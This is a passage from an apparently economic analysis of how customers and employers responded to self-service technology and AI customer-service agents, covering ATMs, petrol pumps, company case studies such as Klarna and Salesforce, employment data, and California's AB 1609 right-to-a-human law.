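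The number of tellers then fell. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page, which includes part-time jobs, gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035.

Oks blames the smartphone, because a cash machine did only part of the teller's job inside the branch, whereas a banking app gave customers little reason to go there. The number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009, mostly in wealthier areas, where people took to digital banking first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects fewer branch visits to reduce the demand for tellers. Bank mergers probably closed some branches too. The timing of the closures fits Oks's account much better than a delayed effect of cash machines, which were already widespread.

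Once these bank customers found they could deposit a cheque by photographing it at home, they no longer had to choose between a teller and a machine, so nobody had to persuade them to prefer the machine.

### Self-service petrol

Drivers had a more obvious reason to switch, because they got a discount. A gas station in Los Angeles tried self-service in 1947, but in 1969 only about 1% of American stations offered it. The share rose to 80% by 1992, as Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek show in *Customer‐employee substitution*.

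| Year | Stations offering self-service | Jobs at all places selling petrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 38.3% | 721,300 |
| 1982 | 58.7% | 698,556 |
| 1987 | 70.5% | 850,189 |
| 1992 | 79.9% | 817,263 |

(The percentages leave out convenience stores that also sell petrol.)

In 1982, petrol from an attendant cost about 7% more than self-service petrol, or 11 cents a gallon in 1992 prices. Drivers who filled the car themselves saved about $1.15 on an average purchase of 10.5 gallons. Basker and colleagues think the oil shocks of 1974 and 1979 made drivers keener to save money, and that people who had learned to use a pump were more willing to use one again.

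Many drivers still paid extra for an attendant. At stations with both kinds of pump, 36% of the petrol sold between 1977 and 1992 came from the full-service ones. Converting a typical pump to self-service saved the station about $1,680 a year in wages but lost it between $5,740 and $10,740 in income from higher prices. Stations seem to have been charging more to drivers who cared less about price, which worked only while enough of those drivers kept coming. Even so, by the early 1990s full-service stations had almost disappeared where self-service was legal.

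Self-service reduced the number of gas station attendants per pump by only about a quarter. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed three attendants instead of four, because few pumps took cards yet and somebody had to collect the money. Total employment rose because stations grew, stayed open longer and added shops, while many stopped doing repairs. In a national survey, the share of station workers who called themselves attendants fell from about 46% in 1979 to 27% in 1992.

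New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, mainly on grounds of safety and jobs. In places with bans, under 5% of pumps were self-service, compared with 70% elsewhere. New Jersey drivers have much the same tastes as their neighbours in Pennsylvania, so this difference comes from the law. The share of station workers in the two states who called themselves attendants rose from 43% to 60%, although the sample was small.

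China, India and Brazil also ban self-service petrol, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Oregon relaxed its ban in 2018 for counties with fewer than 40,000 people. A study found that this change lowered prices, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022).

### Self-checkout and restaurant tablets

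Self-checkout gives shoppers less in return for their work. They rarely get a lower price, and they save time only if the queue is shorter. Shops usually keep some staffed tills, and an employee watches the self-service ones and helps when a barcode won't scan. Still, Buell and colleagues cite a supermarket study in which self-checkout made customers more satisfied, and satisfied customers were more likely to say they would come back.

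Theft has limited self-checkout more clearly than customers' preferences have. Shops rely on customers to scan everything, and some don't. The American discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from thousands of stores in 2024, largely because of losses from unscanned goods. The British grocer Booths began removing it from nearly all its shops in late 2023, saying that customers preferred to deal with staff. But Booths is a small, upmarket chain, so its decision is weak evidence of what most shoppers want.

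The United States still has 3.2 million cashiers, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. The think tank takes this as evidence that customers value being served by people. But that total doesn't show how many cashiers there would be without self-service machines.

Restaurant tablets, which let diners order and pay without waiting for anyone, are its stronger example. The Ziosk tablet appeared in 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013 and is now in thousands of restaurants. Yet 1.9 million Americans work as waiters, slightly below the peak, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1% over the next decade. At Olive Garden, a waiter still greets diners who have a tablet, offers to take their order and checks on them during the meal.

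A tablet can't carry plates or clear a table, so the think tank goes too far when it says the waiter's job has been fully automated "on paper" for more than a decade. A restaurant that stopped taking orders by hand would still need most of its waiters, even if its customers didn't care who served them. Taste better explains why some restaurants use tablets and others don't. The more expensive ones are less likely to use them, although they could easily afford them.

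### When customers have no choice

Companies have also tried to push customers toward the machines. In 1983, Citibank told New York customers with less than $5,000 in their accounts to queue for the machines instead of the tellers, a policy that the Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of two banks* criticized at the time. In 1995, First National Bank of Chicago announced a $3 charge for some visits to a teller. It soon raised the number of free visits from two to four a month and halved the savings balance required for unlimited free visits, according to American Banker's *1st National of Chicago Backs Away From Controversial Teller-Use Fees*.

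By then Citibank was trying to reward customers for using its cash machines. The Roanoke Times' *Citibank Vows to Eliminate Some ATM Fees* reports that the bank dropped a 35-cent charge that customers with low balances had paid to use them. Oks's figures put a bank's cost at 27 cents for a machine transaction and $1.07 for one with a teller, so Citibank had been charging these customers to use its cheaper service. Banks were therefore partly responsible for the slow uptake.

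Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2008), in *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service*, tested compulsion more directly in an experiment on railway tickets and travel information. People forced to use a machine thought worse of both the machine and the company, which in turn affected what they intended to do next. Offering an employee as a fallback offset this damage. Previous experience with self-service machines also helped, but only to some extent.

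A fallback thus makes customers less hostile, but the experiment did not measure whether they adopt the machine faster. A fallback could even slow adoption if people who can always go to the counter never learn to use the machine. The history of banking fits either possibility, since tellers remained available throughout and adoption still took decades. IESE (2012), a Spanish business school, warns that a bad experience when trying a new service option can affect whether customers use it again, so a helpful employee nearby may be most valuable in the first weeks.

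Customers who know a service well seem to react more negatively than novices to being forced to use self-service, according to *Mandatory use of technology-based self-service* (Reinders, Frambach and Kleijnen, 2015). This is awkward for companies, because their most experienced customers are often their most loyal.

On average, the bank customers Buell and colleagues studied were no more satisfied with self-service than with tellers. But about a fifth of customers made unusually heavy use of at least one self-service channel, and they were slightly more satisfied than the rest (by 0.05 on a five-point scale). Other customers became less satisfied the more they used channels they didn't favour. A bank that pushed everyone to the machines would therefore annoy these customers and do little for the heavy users, who already chose self-service.

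The study could also have missed some of the happiest users of self-service. The bank surveyed customers within 24 hours of a branch visit, which left out anyone who had stopped going.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Adam Schickling, Vanguard's chief economist, writes in *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026) that AI's effect on jobs is still in an "ATM phase". If the history of bank tellers is a guide, that phase could last decades and then end quickly. But cash machines, self-service pumps and self-checkout tills handed much of the work to customers, whereas companies present AI agents as doing the work for them.

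Drivers who fill their own tanks do the attendant's job, and the discount in effect pays them for it. If an AI agent finds the booking, applies the rules and issues the refund, the customer does no extra work, so she may accept it sooner and without a discount. Many company bots don't do this much. A bot that makes her rephrase the problem four times gives her extra work, like a self-checkout till that won't read the barcode.

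Customers may also accept bots more slowly because a bot often stands between them and the human agent, which causes gatekeeper aversion. The cash machine stood next to the teller's window, and anyone who disliked it could walk past. A bot's results are also harder to check. People could count the cash or see the petrol gauge move, but a customer promised a refund by a bot may have to wait a week to find out whether the promise was true. She may contact the company again to make sure, as early cash-machine users did.

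Bots can also spread much faster than cash machines did. The United States had about 31 cash machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000, and banks had to buy and install each one. A company can give a new bot to all its customers overnight and replace a bad one just as quickly.

Workers may have fewer kinds of work to move into. Tellers moved from counting cash to selling because the machines of the time couldn't sell, but AI agents can. In the 2026 trial on shopping sites, an AI agent sold as well as the staff did.

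Demand would also have to grow much more to protect jobs. When each bank branch needed a third fewer tellers, banks needed about 50% more branches to keep the same number employed. If a bot settles 60% of requests, a company would need two and a half times as many requests to keep the same number of human agents busy. At 90%, it would need ten times as many. People may contact companies more when it is easy, but few would do so ten times as often.

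## What companies have done with their service staff

Companies have been using AI agents to serve customers since about 2024, and several have said publicly what they did with their staff. Some cut staff and later brought people back. They may have done so because customers wanted humans, the bot performed badly, a union objected or the savings were smaller than expected, though newspapers tend to present these reversals as proof that customers want humans.

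### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

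The figure of 700 was an estimate of work, not a count of redundancies, and it isn't obviously exaggerated. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. For 700 agents to do the same work in a month, each would have to handle nearly four chats at once, which is demanding but possible.

Klarna had already frozen hiring for customer service. Service quality declined and customers became dissatisfied, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. In May 2025 Klarna said it was hiring human agents again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't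 handle complicated questions. A better assistant could remove these complaints, because they are about the quality of its answers.

Klarna says satisfaction never fell, and in November 2025 it reported that customers rated the assistant on a par with human agents. Leggett and Klarna may both be right. If the assistant takes the simple requests and people take the hard ones, the assistant's ratings should be higher. Equal ratings could therefore mean that the bot does worse than a person would with the same requests. The Alibaba trial, which compared similar chats, found that the bot did do worse.

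Klarna did not reduce the assistant's role when it resumed hiring. By November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%, from 49 cents to 44. That saving is modest relative to the work credited to the assistant, but the category also covers operations, so the cost of service alone may have fallen further.

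Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 as staff left and AI took on their work. These figures cover the whole company, not only customer service staff.

Klarna's revenue rose 27% in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating costs, excluding transaction costs, rose 16%. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes this partly to "AI-enabled productivity gains". Revenue growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). Annoyed customers are unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because Klarna had warned in August of weak retail sales in Germany and of an accounting change that lowers its reported revenue.

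On 17 November 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users a new AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026). Eighteen months after its supposed change of heart, the company is automating more kinds of request.

Klarna most likely went back to hiring people because its assistant had trouble with complicated questions, and it kept the assistant because of its lower cost. Klarna earns about $34 a year in revenue per active user, so its customers are closer to the $30 customers in the break-even model than to the $300 ones. A company with such customers can lose many of them before human service pays for itself.

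### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank told Australia's Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank defended the decision at first, and a spokesperson told Information Age that "some roles and work can change" because of technology.

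Commonwealth Bank of Australia said that the AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports the union's reply that calls were rising and staff were working overtime. The union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts and apologised. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The workers could stay in their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave.

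Judging by the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week, 45 job cuts look like too many. At 10 minutes each, those calls would take 333 hours, which is the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. Including the time agents spend waiting between calls might raise that to 15. The average call would have had to last about 51 minutes to justify 45 cuts.

The bank had therefore probably misjudged how much work its bot saved. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said that people remained essential to its service, according to The Market Online, but the bank admitted an error about staffing, not about customers refusing the bot. The Finance Sector Union made the error public. It was also collecting members' accounts of jobs lost to offshoring, another way to cut the cost of a call. A bank without a strong union could have made the same mistake, paid for some overtime and quietly hired again, and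 few people outside would have noticed.

### Starbucks

Starbucks tried to save labour with equipment behind the counter, not with bots that talk to customers. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors in April 2025 that the chain had been cutting labour in its stores, hoping equipment would make up for it, and that this hadn't worked.

By July 2025, sales at existing Starbucks stores had fallen for six quarters in a row, Restaurant Dive reports. Niccol then put an extra $500 million into labour over the following year to support Green Apron Service, a new set of routines that standardises how baristas serve and greet people. Fox Business' *Starbucks CEO sets new time goal for baristas making your order* gives his target as four minutes or less from order to drink.

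Baristas receive an average of $30 an hour in pay and benefits, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, $500 million would pay for about 16.7 million hours of work. That is enough for 10,000 stores to each have one more person behind the counter for about four and a half hours a day over a year, roughly enough to cover the morning rush.

Results improved within a few months. In January 2026, Fast Casual's *Starbucks turnaround* (2026) reported that quarterly revenue had risen 5% to $9.9 billion and that the number of purchases in the United States had grown for the first time in eight quarters. The rise was worth about $470 million, but much of that went on ingredients and wages, and the extra spending held down profits. The company's operating chief wrote in *Starbucks investments in coffeehouse partners are paying off* (Grams, 2026) that in the next quarter sales and profit both grew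 for the first time in more than two years.

Fortune reports that the economist Alex Imas uses Starbucks as his main analogy for how spending will move towards services with a human touch. Starbucks's recovery is weak evidence for that shift, because extra baristas do more than write personal messages on cups. They also shorten the queue and have more time to read order labels, which reduces mistakes. A customer who came back for faster, more accurate coffee might be just as happy with a machine that was as fast and accurate.

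Starbucks also renovated stores and, according to Fortune, cut its menu by 30% and brought back ceramic cups. Any of these changes could have increased sales. The pilot stores would be a better guide than the whole chain if Starbucks compared them with similar stores that kept the old routines. Fast Casual reports promising early results from the pilot.

Starbucks has not given up on machines either. Fortune reports that it gave baristas an AI assistant that helps them fix equipment, and that Niccol wants more automation behind the counter so that they have more time with customers. Customers never have to deal with the machines themselves, so their dislike of bots doesn't hinder this kind of partial automation.

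### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, replaced support staff with AI agents and has not announced a reversal. On a podcast in late August 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. According to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*, this took eight months. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that AI agents had handled 1.5 million customer conversations and people about as many, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores.

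The numbers are at least consistent with each other. If people had handled all 3 million conversations, each of the 9,000 would have taken about 333. The remaining 5,000 took about 300 each, or 10% fewer, as one would expect if the AI took the easier requests. If it did, the equal satisfaction scores are also less impressive, as at Klarna.

Salesforce sells the same AI agents to other companies, so Benioff had a reason to make the cut sound large and painless. He called Salesforce "customer zero" for the product, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff*. He also spoke of "rebalancing" headcount, which can include moving people to other jobs, so 4,000 fewer support posts may not mean 4,000 people out of work.

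Cost is the obvious motive, and Salesforce was probably less likely than a café to lose customers over poor service. Its customers are mostly businesses that keep their sales records in its software, and few would move those records because a support chat went badly. AlgeriaTech reports that a company filing in August 2026 listed 133 more job cuts, mostly in engineering.

### Why reversals are weak evidence

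Well-known companies aren't a random sample, so surveys of service leaders give a better idea of how common cuts are. In both Gartner surveys mentioned at the start, about a fifth of leaders had cut human agents because of AI. In the newer one, more than twice as many had a hiring freeze.

Gartner also forecast in March 2025 that half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. The stable share of companies with cuts neither supports nor contradicts this forecast, because a plan that a company drops before acting on it doesn't affect headcount. A company that planned to cut half its staff but cut only a fifth has also abandoned its plan in a sense, but it has still replaced people.

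A reversal attracts news coverage, whereas a company that stops replacing people who leave has nothing to announce. Such reductions can be large because turnover is high. In *Customer Service Representatives*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 2,666,000 of these jobs in the United States in 2025 and expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to another occupation. That is about 11% of the workforce. At that rate, a company that hired nobody for three years would lose 29% of its agents without dismissing anyone, and probably more, since some people also leave for the same job elsewhere.

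A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the picture. Suppose 1,000 companies have 100 agents each, and 210 of them cut a fifth of their agents because of AI while another 450 freeze hiring. The cuts remove 4,200 jobs. If one in ten of the companies that cut jobs reverses the decision, 420 jobs come back and newspapers run 21 stories about the return of human service. The freezes remove about 4,950 jobs in the first year and produce hardly any stories.

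Companies that buy service from contractors can cut service staff even more quietly by paying for fewer hours. The contractor's staff, who are often in another country, lose the work, while the company's own headcount stays the same. Such cuts would reduce the global call-centre headcount, which has been falling since the end of 2023.

Announced cuts can overstate the effect of AI, because a company that blames AI for redundancies sounds more modern than one that blames weak sales or overhiring. Companies that sell AI have a further reason to blame it. Reversals are often partial. Klarna's assistant did more work after the company resumed hiring, and the recruits were to be what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type" workforce. Shops that removed self-checkout tills did so largely because of theft, so a return to human staff doesn't necessarily show what customers want.

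### Employment of customer service workers

Employment statistics include unpublicized job cuts as well as publicized ones. US figures show a decline in customer service jobs but differ on its speed. The employer survey behind Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* shows a fall of 130,180 in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) reports figures from a household survey. The third row of the table compares the 2025 total with the 2,814,000 jobs in 2024 that WageDex's *Customer Service Representatives* takes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

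| Source | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Employer survey | Employees | Down 4.8% in the year to May 2025 |
| Household survey | Full-time employees | Down 10.2% in 2024 and 0.4% in 2025 |
| Base figures for official projections | All jobs | Down 5.3% from 2024 to 2025 |

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the employer survey combines three years of responses, which makes it hard to date a sudden change. The household survey's estimates fluctuate because it reaches few people in any one occupation. It also shows higher full-time employment in 2025 (1.93 million) than in 2021 (1.86 million), so some of the later fall may just reverse the hiring of 2022 and 2023.

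Official forecasters seem to have underestimated the decline in customer service jobs. They projected a loss of 5.5% between 2024 and 2034, or about 155,000 jobs. The employment figure they start from fell by 148,000 in the first year alone, though part of that drop may be a revision rather than real losses. They now project a further 5% loss by 2035.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they revised in August 2026 with data to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses in the economy as a whole. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in less exposed occupations has grown by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19%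 lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the gap mainly to reduced hiring of young people rather than to more of them leaving. Hiring freezes would produce this pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows a similar gap among customer service representatives, whose employment has fallen noticeably in the two youngest age groups and grown in all the older ones.

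Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is good at using written knowledge and worse at what workers learn through practice. This fits customer service well, since new agents mostly handle common requests by following written procedures, which a bot can also do. Experienced agents have also learned which exceptions a supervisor will approve and how to calm an angry caller.

The researchers warn that these patterns don't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before people widely used generative AI, and it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Their estimates also depend more on the choice of method once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

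Other studies differ on the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes Danish research that found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether employers encouraged the use of AI. Another study found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. In customer service, offshoring is another possible cause, because jobs moved abroad disappear from American payrolls just as automated jobs do.

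These data say even less about customers, because hiring falls whether they like the bot or can't avoid it.

### How quickly staffing has changed

Bots at Klarna and Salesforce quickly took on a large share of conversations. Klarna's assistant was handling two-thirds of chats within a month of its launch, and the company reported the same share of inquiries in May 2025. The increase in its workload from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853 therefore probably came mostly from Klarna having more customers, not from the assistant learning to settle harder requests. Better models may raise the share, but Klarna's experience suggests that it can rise in steps with long pauses between them.

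Staff numbers usually fall more slowly than the bot's share of conversations rises, because companies rely on turnover to shrink their teams and because the requests left to people take longer. Salesforce was an exception, cutting 44% of its support staff in eight months. The staff who stay get the harder work. Leggett expects companies to automate simple inquiries fully and leave the more nuanced ones to people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some companies to keep their own service centres to stand out from competitors, particularly for complicated matters such as refunds and insurance cover.

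If all American employers had stopped replacing service workers who left the occupation, the number of service workers would have fallen by about 11% in a year. It fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, so employers were still filling more than half of those vacancies. They did some of that hiring because some customers insist on a person, and the rest because demand was growing, bots couldn't yet do the work, or they hadn't tried bots.

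## Laws that give customers a right to a person

Some employers still hire human agents because they would lose customers if no person answered the phone. Customers who can't easily leave lack that influence, but they can vote, and so can the agents whose jobs bots threaten. California responded to their complaints with the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, promising "Less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

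### What the California law requires

California's AB 1609 (CalMatters, 2026) is a law that covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California. During its customer service hours, a covered company must let these customers ask for a human agent with an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day.

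After the first connection, the company must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total of those waits under an hour. So a customer could wait 15 minutes for an agent and another hour between transfers, all within the limits. The agent can be anyone who serves customers for the company, including a contractor abroad, and need not be able to solve the problem.

The company may not present a bot as human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the bot for a human, the company must disclose that the bot is a machine. The disclosure must be in the medium the bot uses, so a voice agent would have to make it aloud.

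Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. Outages and emergencies also excuse a company that doesn't comply.

The law's exemptions exclude some of the customers with the least choice of provider. Credit reporting agencies, which keep files on people who never chose to deal with them, are exempt, and so are hospitals when they communicate about care or billing. Telecom and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state regulator's service rules. The law also doesn't cover free services, and its 15-minute limit doesn't apply to email, web forms or voicemail. Most people in the Johns Hopkins poll wanted a right to a person in medicine and public services,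 but this law covers only private businesses and exempts hospitals.

### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, first proposed a five-minute limit, according to his office's press release, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). The table shows how the terms changed.

| Version | Time limit for reaching a person | Other terms |
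|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 minutes | Company must display a phone number |
| March 2026 | 5 minutes, with at most 10 minutes on hold in total | Service from 8 am to 6 pm, apparently including by phone |
| April 2026 | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes | Company must estimate the wait and let customers choose text, email or phone |
| Enacted | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or give an appointment within one business day | No duty to start a phone line, wait estimates dropped |

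In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) wrote for a coalition of business groups that the five-minute limit was infeasible. It argued that the hours required by the March version could force each company to hire several hundred call-centre workers or more, partly because the bill did not specify a time zone. It also argued that a compulsory phone line would require "hundreds, if not thousands" of workers per business. Legislators removed both the hours and the phone-line requirements, so these estimates are of little use for judging the cost of the final law.

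The coalition also argued that time limits would make agents hurry. It gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move a pension, and said a rushed check could let a fraudster through. That worry is reasonable for a ten-minute limit on hold time, but less so for a one-hour limit that a company only has to try to meet.

CalChamber (2026) still opposed the bill in a letter of 15 June, after legislators had added the option of an appointment. It asked for 48 hours to arrange contact with a person, and warned that companies might otherwise have to "staff for peak demand conditions at all times". It also wanted the duty to apply only after the bot had failed. The enacted law doesn't require the bot to fail first, so a customer can ask for a person as soon as the bot answers.

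The Communications Workers of America, District 9, a union with many members who serve customers, sponsored the bill. It told legislators that bots trap people in loops of scripted answers and could displace workers. Other unions and the campaign group TechEquity supported it, while banks, insurers, travel companies and technology groups opposed it. The Assembly passed the bill by 56 votes to 16 in May.

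The union's two aims don't always coincide. The law gives customers access to a person, but a company can provide that person through an overseas contractor, which doesn't benefit American workers. Zbur's office had promised that businesses could continue using automation. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, by contrast, kept attendants in work by barring customers from using the pumps.

Legislators relied on fairly weak evidence about what customers want. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) begins its analysis with "Generative AI chatbots have become increasingly prevalent, and everybody hates them". It cites a 2024 Callvu survey of 594 people, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant at once, though that preference had weakened by October. The survey is better evidence about time limits. Only about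 13% said they would wait 11 minutes or longer, so many customers would give up on a person, or turn to the bot, before a 15-minute limit ran out.

### Narrower laws and laws elsewhere

California had already passed a narrower law for food delivery platforms, AB 578, in October 2025. It lets customers reach a person if the platform's automated system can't resolve their problem, the condition the business coalition wanted in AB 1609. The trade publication Contact Center Pipeline called AB 578 a "warning shot" against phone menus and chatbots that trap customers, and said similar rules were conceivable for travel cancellations, subscriptions and insurance claims. Within a year, AB 1609 had extended the right to customers of large companies in all these businesses.

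Two earlier California disclosure laws did not fully cover customer service. A 2018 law bans companies from using a bot to deceive people online into buying something, but only if the company intends to mislead them about whether they are dealing with a bot. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) explains that a 2025 law requires disclosure for companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, but exempts bots used only for customer service. A bill that would have required every bot to identify itself stalled in 2025. Under AB 1609, a prosecutor no longer has to prove intent, at least against large companies.

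Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The exception covers fewer cases as bots become harder to tell from people. Judging by the disclosure experiments, the duty will probably cost companies most in unsolicited sales calls.

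Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let customers who are considering a loan or insurance policy through a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before signing. Disclosure alone does not give customers this right. The European Commission has also consulted on a wider right to human contact as part of its planned Digital Fairness Act.

Spain passed a stricter law than California's in December 2025. It applies to companies with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in turnover, and to providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. These businesses may not rely on machines alone, and must answer 95% of requests for a person within three minutes on average. They have until late December 2026 to adapt. Spain's lower size threshold covers many more companies relative to its economy, and the three-minute limit gives them much less room to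 steer impatient customers towards a bot.

Two US senators proposed the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. The bill would require agents to disclose their location and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to an American call centre on request. This would protect domestic jobs more directly than AB 1609, because a company could not meet a request by transferring the customer to an agent overseas. According to the California Senate analysis, federal efforts of this kind had not succeeded by June 2026.

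### How a guaranteed person affects staffing

AB 1609 doesn't specify how many agents companies must employ. The number they need depends on how many customers ask for a person, how many the bot fails to help, and whether companies serve them immediately or by appointment.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 contacts over a ten-hour day from customers the law protects, with 800 an hour for eight hours and 1,800 an hour for the other two. A human agent takes ten minutes per contact and is busy 85% of the time. Before the law, the bot answers everyone and settles 60% of requests. The company hides its phone number, so half of the customers whose requests the bot doesn't settle give up. The figures in the table are illustrative.

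| Situation | Contacts that reach a person | Agents needed if appointments spread the work evenly | Agents needed to serve everyone during the busy hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 20 in 100 | 39 | 71 |
| Everyone tries the bot, and all the customers it fails reach a person | 40 in 100 | 78 | 141 |
| Half ask for a person at once | 70 in 100 | 137 | 247 |
| A fifth ask for a person at once | 52 in 100 | 102 | 184 |
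| A fifth ask at once, and the bot settles 90% | 28 in 100 | 55 | 99 |

In this example, a right that applied only after the bot had failed would double the number of agents. A right to skip the bot would multiply it by about three and a half if half the customers used it. The business coalition's failed amendment could therefore have mattered more to staffing than the time limit.

Callback appointments greatly reduce the cost of complying. A company that had to answer everyone promptly would need nearly twice as many agents during its busy hours, which is what CalChamber feared. A company that books some callers into quieter hours can manage with far fewer, but it would have to keep those appointments, and some customers would miss the call or solve the problem themselves first.

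Under the law, a company needs a minimum number of agents, which better bots can reduce but not eliminate. If the bot settled every request and a fifth of customers still asked for a person, the company would need 39 agents, as many as before the law. If nobody asked, it would need only enough staff to answer an occasional request. The minimum therefore depends on how many customers prefer a person, and it will fall if more customers come to trust the bot.

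The law also makes a bot's failures more expensive for the company. In the earlier example, the bot costs $0.50 per contact, a human agent costs $6, and the bot resolves 60% of contacts. The company pays $1.70 per contact if half the customers the bot fails to help give up, and $2.90 if they all reach a person. Raising the bot's success rate to 90% saves $0.90 per contact in the first case and $1.80 in the second. A law meant to protect access to people could therefore encourage companies to invest more in automation.

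Software companies are already adapting. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs to human agents into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Under that pricing, Zendesk also loses revenue when its bot can't resolve a conversation.

InternetWorks, a group of online companies, told the Senate committee that the bill would discourage useful bots. It feared that offering a chatbot to even a few users would require a company to provide human support to all its users, so companies would offer help pages instead. The enacted law applies to large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot, so they could not avoid it by removing the bot. They might avoid it by moving support to email and web forms, which the 15-minute limit doesn't cover.

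### Whether a guaranteed person makes people more willing to try a bot

Most of Gartner's respondents called a guaranteed route to a person essential, and having one makes a bot less risky to try. If a legal right to a person had the same effect as the employee fallback in the railway experiment, the share of customers who immediately ask for a person could fall from half to a fifth, and the company in the table would need 102 agents instead of 137.

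But guaranteeing access to a person also makes it easier for customers to skip the bot, and nobody has tested which effect is larger under a law like this. The result probably depends on how long customers wait for a person. In Lorikeet's poll, a 15-minute wait made the bot about as popular as the human agent, so a company that made customers wait the full 15 minutes could still send many of them to its bot. The original five-minute limit would have left companies less room to do so. The April version's requirement to estimate the wait might also have increased bot use, since showing people average times raised chatbot use in the experiments by Kagan and colleagues.

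### Before the law takes effect

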